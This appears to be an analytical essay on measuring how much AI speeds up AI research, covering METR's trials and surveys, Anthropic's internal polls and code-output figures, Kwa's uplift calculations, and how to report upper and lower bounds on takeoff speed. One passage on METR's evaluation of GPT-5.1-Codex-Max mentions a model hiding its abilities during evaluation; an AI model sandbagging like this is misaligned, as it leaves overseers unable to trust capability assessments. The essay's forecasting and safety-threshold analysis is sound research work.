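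No one can do 24 hours of unassisted work in an eight-hour day, so if the estimates are right, people worked at least three times as fast on those days as they would have without AI. This minimum doesn't apply to the other 92% of days, and Epoch AI doesn't calculate an average uplift. The estimates are also uncertain, because the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest on the median change, and nobody has checked them against human estimates. If they were all twice as long as they should be, the 24-hour threshold would be 12 hours. A constant error like this wouldn't produce the upward trend, but a gradual shift towards wordier code might.

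Epoch AI says the results are only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. As in METR's study, the bound holds only if the models don't underestimate how long the work would take humans.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Researchers can ask people directly about the value of their work, which transcripts don't show. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. Three questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work had median answers between 1.4 and 2.

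One of these questions asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of last month's value they would have delivered without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should have answered "half" to the third, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because people working in parallel lose time to coordination, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Respondents seem to have given rough impressions, so the gap between 1.4 and 2 probably reflects the wording as much as any real difference.

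As METR expected, people reported a larger gain in speed than in value. If they were thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, an accurate answer of 3 for speed would be an upper bound on the rise in value. But developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so both the speed and value figures may be too high. They are people's best estimates of their own work, and provide neither an upper nor a lower bound.

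METR gives more reasons to doubt the self-reported gains. Its own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suggests this may be because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong experiences with AI. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample, so the medians may not apply to leading AI companies.

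The changes respondents reported over time may be more useful than their estimates for any single date. Asked the same question about three dates, the median respondent put the value of AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If people exaggerated by the same factor each time, the growth rate between dates would be unaffected. However, they had to recall the 2025 value from memory, and may have underestimated it because the tools have improved so much since.

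### Polls inside Anthropic

The gains reported by Anthropic's staff have grown much larger over time. In an early survey, employees reported a 50% increase in productivity and said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. In the March 2026 poll, the median answer was four times as much output. By October, according to Brinsa, staff answering informal polls with emoji reactions said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work.

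These figures don't form a trend, because different people answered different questions. METR (2026) reviewed an internal survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing could have influenced the answers, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

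In its March poll, Anthropic asked a better question, about output on the kinds of projects staff would have been working on regardless. This should have excluded much of the work that people do only because AI makes it easy. An accurate answer about old tasks would be a lower bound on the rise in value. But METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, and Anthropic itself expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below four. If staff overestimated the uplift, their answers don't establish a lower bound.

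### From eight times as much code to researcher uplift

Company records of output don't depend on workers' impressions of their own speed. Anthropic's merged code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, Kwa tried to estimate how much of the rise reflected higher productivity.

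The simplest version of Kwa's calculation assumes that coding took half of working time before AI and that σ between code and other research work is 1, which gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Changing σ hardly affects the result here, although it usually has a large effect in such calculations.

To see why, let g be the factor by which AI raises the code written in an hour, and c the share of time spent on coding before AI. Researcher uplift U is then

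U = [c × g^(σ−1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(σ−1))

People also change how long they spend on coding, by a factor of (g/U)^(σ−1). Total code output, M, therefore changes by

M = g × (g/U)^(σ−1)

Anthropic reported M = 8 but did not report g. The two equations determine g and U for each σ. The table compares these values with the uplift that would follow if Anthropic had instead reported an eightfold rise in code per hour.

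| σ | Code per hour (g) if output is 8 times | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if output is 8 times | Uplift if code per hour is 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 | 5.7 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so people spend less of their time coding. To still merge eight times as much code, they must code extremely fast, and the time this frees raises the rest of their output. When σ is high, people spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller gain per hour explains the same increase in merged code. The two effects almost cancel out.

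They do so because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), and at that value a small change in σ away from 1 has no effect on U. If code output had risen a hundredfold, the estimate would be about 3.8 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 26 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least about 0.5, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 17% of their time coding and don't write code 23 times as fast. At σ = 0, code output could not have reached eight times its earlier level, since people would have had no use for more than twice as much code. This reasoning assumes that people choose the most productive mix of work. If researchers write extra code because they enjoy it or because agents make it easy, that also raises output and makes σ look higher than it is.

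The share of time spent coding matters much more than σ. Kwa set this share at half because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked thought reasonable. With σ at 1, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 60% gives 3.5. Uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI.

### What a line of code is worth

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up the writing of low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than high-stakes code, such as changes to a major training run. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two kinds, an eightfold rise in output implies that they now write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8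 times as fast. Researcher uplift is then about 2.5. It falls to 2.3 if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time, and rises to 2.7 if it used to take 30%.

Kwa's lower range of about 1.8 to 2.1 combines this smaller speed-up on high-stakes code with an adjustment for AI-assisted code being wordier. The adjustment is based on METR's early-2025 trial, in which changes that developers made with AI had about 1.83 times as many lines (interval 1.22 to 2.57). The adjustment alone lowers the simple estimate from 2.8 to 2.1.

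The 1.83 figure comes from ten developers using the tools of early 2025, so it's a weak guide to Anthropic's code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, though newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025.

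The rise since then could still include a lot of code that does little for research. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time. METR's transcript study gives another reason for caution, because lines of committed code explained only about 46% of the daily variation in estimated work for the one person Deng checked.

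Other assumptions make Kwa's figure too low. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic also counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months as a contributor, so newcomers who write a little code with AI lower the average.

These assumptions leave a wide range around Kwa's best estimate of 2.5. Uplift is about 1.6 if coding took a third of the time and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy. It is about 3.9 if coding took 60% of the time, the extra lines are all as useful as the old ones, and AI gives a 1.3-fold uplift on everything else.

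In the first quarter of 2026, code output was 5.8 times the baseline, which gives an uplift of 2.4 by Kwa's simplest method. Staff reported an uplift of 4 in the March poll. For both figures to be right, AI would have had to make work outside coding about 2.8 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that the poll answers amounted to everyone working 1.55 times as fast. If that is right, both the poll answers and the estimate from code output overstate uplift.

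### How a large uplift fits with less than a doubling of progress

Kwa applies Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55 to AI progress as a whole, so an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Redwood Research's own method, which applies the exponent only to algorithms, gives about 1.5.

Both results are below 2, so an uplift above 2 can be consistent with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Anthropic added that the gains were mainly in engineering and much less in research judgement. The timing also helps reconcile the figures, because the statement came at the start of the quarter in which code output reached eight times its baseline. The previous quarter's figure of 5.8 gives a research speed-up of about 1.6 with Kwa's version of the formula and 1.4 with Redwood Research's.

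Estimates of how much uplift is needed to double the speed of progress differ much more. Kwa's formula puts it at 3.5, Redwood Research guesses 5, and Redwood Research understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which means about 40 if it was observing the fourfold gain from the March poll. Under a simple power law, a requirement of 40 implies an exponent on labour of about 0.19, so Kwa's uplift figure of 2.8 would speed up progress by only about 20%. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's requirement is far too high, but Anthropic hasn't published its method.

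Kwa is not reassured by a speed-up below 2, because a measure that counts only AI's contribution can stay low while the total pace of progress rises quickly. Compute is tripling every year, which by the same formula raises research input by about 60% a year even without AI's contribution. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times its starting level, though AI alone would have only just doubled it. Progress would speed up by less than 5.1 times, since ideas also get harder to find.

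### Newer company figures

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing several indicators of how much work AI does in their research. Most describe the amount of work or AI's share of it, so converting them into a speed requires further assumptions.

| Company | Figure | What it measures | Why it isn't a research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code by Claude, May 2026 | Share of one kind of output | The total could rise or stay the same |
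| Anthropic | 26% of research and development done with only high-level supervision, August 2026 | Share of work that AI does largely alone | Depends on which work counts and what people do instead |
| Anthropic | A set piece of training code made 52 times as fast, April 2026 | Quality of the result on one task | Measures how fast the code runs, and not how fast people work |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August 2026 | Running time of agents | Agents may be slow, repeat work or fail |
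| OpenAI | Record number of experiments per researcher, August 2026 | Volume of research activity | More compute also allows more experiments |

Claude's share of the code was probably higher than 80%. If Claude had written exactly 80% of eight times the old amount of code, people would still have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before. That is hard to believe when one employee at the company reported writing no code for five months. But a higher share would not raise the estimate of uplift, because the eightfold output already includes everything Claude wrote.

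The share of work done with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March according to Chan and colleagues, is more relevant to full automation. It leaves out work where AI did most of the job but a person stayed closely involved, so it's a lower bound on how much AI contributes, but not on speed. Suppose people keep doing 100 hours of work and AI adds the equivalent of 35 hours on tasks nobody did before. AI's share is then 26%, although it has replaced none of the old work. Since Anthropic published only totals, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from such new tasks.

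OpenAI says progress probably won't keep pace with its own figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and because compute also limits progress. High-level planning remains a tiny part of what its researchers delegate to agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but this measures usage rather than benefit.

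Anthropic has also estimated its research speed-up directly. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but according to Brinsa, the private version of its August risk report gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. The public wording reads like an upper limit, although the private figure was a best estimate. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the July models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

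### Working back from the measured pace

METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October, and we can work backwards from this to the researcher uplift. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, algorithmic progress must be about 2.2 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, this requires a researcher uplift of 4.2.

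That is a third of the twelvefold speed that Anthropic's staff reported the same month, which suggests that they were exaggerating, though this depends on the exponent on labour. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the uplift that fits METR's estimate falls from 14 at 0.3 to 3.1 at 0.7. With an exponent of 0.3, staff could be 12 times as productive while AI progressed only about 1.7 times as fast.

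METR's estimate is uncertain and the emoji polls are very loose evidence, but better surveys alone would not settle how much AI speeds up progress. Without a measurement of how much labour matters relative to compute, the same research speed-up is consistent with either a threefold or a fourteenfold gain in what each researcher can do.

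## Errors from mixing upper and lower bounds, and how to report them

A correct bound can still lead to a wrong conclusion about takeoff speed, usually because someone treats the bound as a forecast or combines it with a figure that measures something else.

### High ceilings and low floors

A high upper bound on takeoff speed isn't evidence that takeoff will be fast. Suppose someone thinks speeds of 2, 10 and 50 are equally likely, which gives an average of about 21. A proof that the speed can't exceed 100 wouldn't change that average, but a proof that it can't exceed 20 would rule out 50 and lower the average to 6. Learning an upper bound can therefore lower this person's estimate but never raise it. An upper bound of 100 is a reason to expect a faster takeoff only for someone who had wrongly believed the maximum was lower.

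Studies of extreme cases are easy to misread in this way. Ord includes equations in which capability reaches infinity because the aim is to explore "the most explosive possibilities". But Ord's main result is that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

The same mistake with lower bounds makes AI look less useful than it is. At the lower bound of the interval in METR's late-2025 trial, developers took 9% longer with AI. A trial with fewer developers would probably have had a wider interval, with an even larger slowdown at its lower bound, although AI would have helped the developers just as much.

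METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows a better use of an upper bound. METR treats benchmark results as "rough upper-bound estimates" of what a model can do in the real world, because agents rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks. If a model's results are below what a particular threat would require, its real abilities should be too. Results high enough for the threat wouldn't show that the model was dangerous, and METR would need other evidence. The upper bound also depends on the model not hiding its abilities, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that training had given the model no incentive to hide them.

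### Models that are only partly conservative

Davidson and Houlden are right that holding compute fixed in their simulation is conservative. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make progress two to three times as fast. But Davidson also said there that the model keeps r above 1 for too long, and that one of its biggest weaknesses is the lack of careful thought about where AI systems would get new training data. The first problem makes the simulated takeoff too fast, and the second probably does too.

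An estimate of takeoff speed can be too high even if one of its assumptions is conservative. Suppose a simulation gives a takeoff speed of 6. Holding compute fixed makes this too low by a factor of 2, and two other assumptions make it too high by factors of 1.5 and 2. The corrected speed is 6 × 2 / (1.5 × 2), or 4, so the simulation overestimates the speed. To call the result a lower bound, an analyst would have to show that the assumptions that lower the estimate outweigh the ones that raise it.

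"Conservative" is also ambiguous. Forecasters usually use it to mean assuming slow progress, while someone planning safety measures might use it to mean preparing for fast progress. It is clearer to say whether an assumption makes the estimate too slow or too fast.

### Multiplying several high values

Suppose takeoff speed is the product of three independent factors, each with a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 4. An analyst who multiplies the three 90th percentiles gets 64 and might present this as the 90th percentile for speed. But each factor has a 10% chance of exceeding 4, so the chance that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

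The product exceeds 64 somewhat more often than that, because one very high factor can make up for a lower one. If the factors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the chance is about 1.3%. The true 90th percentile of the product is about 27, less than half of 64. Multiplying the three 10th percentiles, which are each 1, gives 1, which is too low because the true 10th percentile of the product is about 2.4.

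This problem does not arise with strict ceilings. If each of three factors can never exceed 4, their product can never exceed 64, though that bound may be far above any likely value. The problem also disappears if the factors always rise and fall together, because then all three exceed 4 in the same 10% of cases.

Davidson and Houlden ran into this problem when they estimated how much more efficient AI training could become than human learning. They gave a range in orders of magnitude for each of seven possible sources of improvement, then added up the high ends, which is the same as multiplying the factors themselves. The total was 12 orders of magnitude. They thought this was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10.

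A reader then pointed out that the seven high ends add up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept 10 in the main results. Some reduction from 14 makes sense, because the seven sources are unlikely to all reach their high ends together. By the same reasoning, the sum of the low ends, 4, is probably too low, but the paper doesn't adjust it.

Davidson also reran the simulation with 16 in place of 10. The chance of more than three years of progress within a year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by roughly ten percentage points. This guess therefore affects the forecast of a very fast takeoff much more than the forecast of a moderately fast one.

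### Intervals from a model that may be wrong

A statistical interval covers only the sources of error that the analyst included. For example, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR includes models from other developers, the estimate drops to 1.4, which is outside the interval. The interval accounts for noise in the scores under one method, but not for the possibility that another method is better.

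Changing one assumption in a takeoff model can move its forecast by more than a year. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, and the second is judging whether a benchmark improvement has real value. The second is harder to learn because feedback is slow and unclear.

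In the main version of ronbodkin's model, AI improves much more slowly at the second skill, by 0.5 standard deviations for each year's worth of progress, compared with 3 for the first. The model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both skills, the date moves to June 2027, 20 months earlier. A simulation that set both rates at 3 and varied everything else would produce a range of dates, but that range wouldn't reflect uncertainty about whether 3 was right for the second skill.

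Analysts can allow for doubts about a model by giving some weight to the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose a simulation gives a 5% chance of a takeoff speed above 20. An analyst is 80% confident in the model and would put the chance at 30% if the model were wrong. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. The 30% is a judgement, but reporting only the simulation's 5% would assume that the model is certainly right.

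### Present uplift and progress after full automation

Under the growth equation, even if AI already doubles the pace of progress, full automation need not at least double it too. Suppose AI doubled every researcher's output once and never improved on that. Progress would speed up at first, but researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace would gradually fall back to the rate set by growth in the research workforce. The doubled pace lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing or something else makes up the difference.

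Today's speed-up isn't an upper bound either, because the research workforce can grow in new ways after full automation. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster software would improve even without a software intelligence explosion, assuming that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. One of the two factors behind the estimated speed-up is faster growth in the size and quality of the research workforce.

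Extrapolating from the present speed-up, Cotra wrote in November that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement, and also called the extrapolation naive. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that Cotra's condition holds. But a bottleneck might appear only once progress is much faster. Repeating Cotra's claim without its condition turns a conditional projection into a prediction.

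### A false bracket

Within a week in February 2026, METR published a probable lower bound and a soft upper bound on how much AI helps with programming. It would be easy to combine them into a range for the research speed-up, as follows:

1. In the late-2025 trial, ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI. This makes them 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as fast, and METR thinks the trial's estimates are probably too low.
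2. In the transcript study, the largest time saving among seven METR staff was about 13-fold, and METR calls such figures a soft upper bound on each person's uplift.
3. Redwood Research's exponent converts faster labour into faster algorithmic progress. This gives 1.22^0.55, or about 1.1, and 13^0.55, or about 4.1.

Concluding that AI makes AI research between 1.1 and 4.1 times as fast would be a mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but neither number is a bound on the research speed-up.

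The two figures describe different people. The trial measured open-source developers, and the transcripts came from staff at a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Neither group was training leading AI models. A lower bound for one group and an upper bound for the other don't give a valid range for either, let alone for a third group such as Anthropic's researchers. The 13 also comes from just one of the seven staff. For the person with the smallest saving, about 1.5-fold, the same calculation gives an upper end of 1.25.

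The trial and the transcripts also cover different tasks. Developers in the trial held back some of the work they expected AI to help with most, while the transcripts contain only work that people chose to do with an AI agent.

The measures also differ. Developers in the trial recorded their times with and without AI, whereas the transcript study used a language model's estimates of the unassisted times. Redwood Research's exponent applies to a speed-up of the whole job, including meetings and writing, so it doesn't apply to either figure. The table shows how the range changes if AI helps only with coding, coding takes half of working time, and only two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms.

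| Calculation | From the trial | From the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the measured tasks | 1.22 | 13 |
| Raised to the power 0.55 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Same, but with coding as half of the job | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| Same, but with a third of progress from larger training runs | 1.04 | 1.7 |

The last row isn't a valid range either. METR's later estimates imply that by October 2026, AI alone was making Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast, which is above the supposed maximum of 1.7. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the transcripts behind the 1.7 show what METR's own staff did in January.

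Even as a lower bound for the ten developers, 1.22 is uncertain. Given the trial's interval, the lower end of the false bracket could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.3. The trial's 47 new developers saved only 4%, which would put that end at 1.02. The exponent of 0.55 is also a central guess, whereas a cautious lower bound would need a low exponent and a cautious upper bound a high one. With 0.3 and 0.7, the ends of the range that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible, the false bracket runs from 1.06 to 6.0.

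*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts claiming that METR's trial had found an 18% productivity boost, although METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

A valid bracket needs an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity, for the same people and period. Researchers could get closer to this by measuring the uplift of one AI company's staff on both old and new tasks in the same month. Under Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions, the staff's uplift in value would lie between these two figures. Converting that range into a research speed-up would still require bounds on the effect of labour on research speed.

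### The dispute over Davidson and Houlden's presentation

Careful authors can also present a figure in a way that gives readers too much confidence in it. Davidson and Houlden originally introduced their paper as an answer to "exactly how big" a software intelligence explosion would be. In the online discussion, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than the evidence could support.

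The reader's main example was the paper's estimate that the brain's learning algorithm has room for 3 to 30 times fundamental improvement. The reader asked why it couldn't be 300 times or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. Some of the evidence on the initial speed-up also consisted of guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader expected most people to skip the details, see a long paper with a simulation, and assume that strong evidence supported the headline forecast. Some might make important decisions based on it.

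Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. A simulation shows what the guesses imply and lets others substitute their own. Davidson also pointed to the paper's warnings about its exact numbers, and said an earlier draft had more warnings, which reviewers found excessive.

Davidson also disputed the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion. For example, r could already be below 1 when AI research becomes fully automated, in which case the explosion would fade early. The interviews about improvements beyond the brain also contained some information, because the experts could have suggested none but suggested several large ones.

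Davidson did agree with the critic that the estimate of fundamental improvements was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty was probably wider than the simulation's range. Davidson removed the word "exactly", explaining that it was meant to contrast the paper with an earlier one that hadn't estimated the size of an explosion. Davidson also added warnings that guesswork strongly affects the results and that the limits of software remain a massive uncertainty.

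Both sides have a good case. Because the model was formal, a reader could find the mistake in the sum of the high ends, and Davidson could test how much it mattered. Neither could have done this with a bare guess that a very fast takeoff had a 20% chance. But someone who sees only the 20% can't tell how much of it depends on a partly guessed estimate of the limits of software. Authors can keep the model and meet much of this objection by stating the weakest important input next to the headline result.

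### How to report a bound

A useful report of a bound has four parts:

1. **Quantity, period and condition.** State what the number measures, when it applies and what has to be true for it to hold. The unit alone isn't enough. Davidson and Houlden use years of progress per calendar year for AI itself, while Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses it for physical technologies such as batteries and robots.
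2. **Assumptions and their directions.** For each assumption, state whether it makes the figure too high or too low, or that the direction is unknown.
3. **Ceiling, floor and best estimate.** Give these separately, and state when nobody has established one of them.
4. **What would overturn it.** For a ceiling or a floor, one reliable measurement beyond it is enough. For a best estimate, describe the evidence that would change it substantially.

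The most important conditions belong in the same sentence as the number, because people often share a result without the surrounding text. Many readers of METR's paper on time horizons thought the trend applied to all tasks, but METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this restriction at length, but METR later wished that the blog post had made it clearer.

METR expected the main chart from its early-2025 trial to be shared on its own, so it put key facts about the developers and their projects in the chart's title and subtitle. It considered emphasising the stronger finding, that developers overestimate AI's help, but decided this would play down the slowdown it had measured. METR generally tries to write the most accurate summary it can at every length, because others will write short summaries if the researchers don't.

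In a report on METR's assessment, AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This conveys the central figure, but a reader could take it to mean that Anthropic releases models twice as often or that its staff work twice as fast. The format can help prevent such misreadings, and the table uses it to list the main assumptions behind METR's estimate.

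| Assumption | Effect on the estimate if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier models were as capable as their scores suggest | Too high if they were better than their scores |
| Progress on well-specified tasks represents progress on all tasks | Too high if open-ended work is improving more slowly |
| The pace has been constant since October 2025 | Too low for the present if the pace has kept rising |
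| Anthropic's models alone are the right comparison | Too high if the trend across all developers is a better guide |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend could be the better guide. With the conditions included, the claim could read:

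> METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This estimate does not directly measure the pace after full automation. It would fall if new tests showed that Anthropic's older models were better than their original scores suggested.

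This version is much longer than AP's sentence and too long for a headline. "On well-specified tasks" and "probably" are the words to keep in a shorter version.

### When a decision needs a best estimate

Careful bounds can be too wide to guide decisions. In the February article, Cotra argues that much of the disagreement over AI risk and policy comes from differing expectations of takeoff speed. Many people who worry less about the risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If we knew only that takeoff speed would be between 1 and 50, people on both sides could keep their views and the policies based on them.

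Companies also have to make yes-or-no decisions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 doesn't show whether progress has reached it. In July, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 5 model did not cross the threshold. By November, according to Cotra, the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

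Bounds are enough to settle a decision when the range they allow falls entirely on one side of the relevant threshold. If the threshold were a speed-up of 2, a reliable upper bound of 1.6 would show Anthropic that the speed-up had not reached it, and a reliable lower bound of 2.2 would show that the speed-up had passed it. When the threshold lies between the bounds, the decision depends on probabilities and costs. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if progress had doubled. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of a doubling is above 10%.

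A best estimate alone can mislead here too. Someone whose best estimate was 1.7 might conclude that the threshold was still some way off and do nothing. But if they also gave a 30% chance to a speed-up above 2, the expected benefit of the precaution would be $30 million, three times its cost.
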